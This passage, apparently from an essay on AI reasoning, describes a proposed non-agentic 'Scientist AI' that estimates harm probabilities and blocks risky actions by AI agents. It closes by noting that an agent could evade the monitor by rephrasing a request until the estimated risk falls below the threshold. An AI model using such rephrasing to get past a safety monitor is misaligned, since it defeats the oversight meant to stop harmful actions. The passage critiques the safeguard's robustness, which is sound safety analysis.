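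In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would not be an agent. It would generate theories that explain its data, weight them by their posterior probabilities, and answer questions by averaging over them. Trained neural networks would approximate these calculations, which are far too large to do exactly. Like Jaynes's robot, the system would reason without goals of its own. It could still screen the actions of AI agents and block any whose estimated probability of causing harm was too high. This safeguard would depend heavily on R2. If the system's estimates varied with wording as much as Gemini's did, an agent could keep rephrasing a request until the estimated risk fell below the limit.
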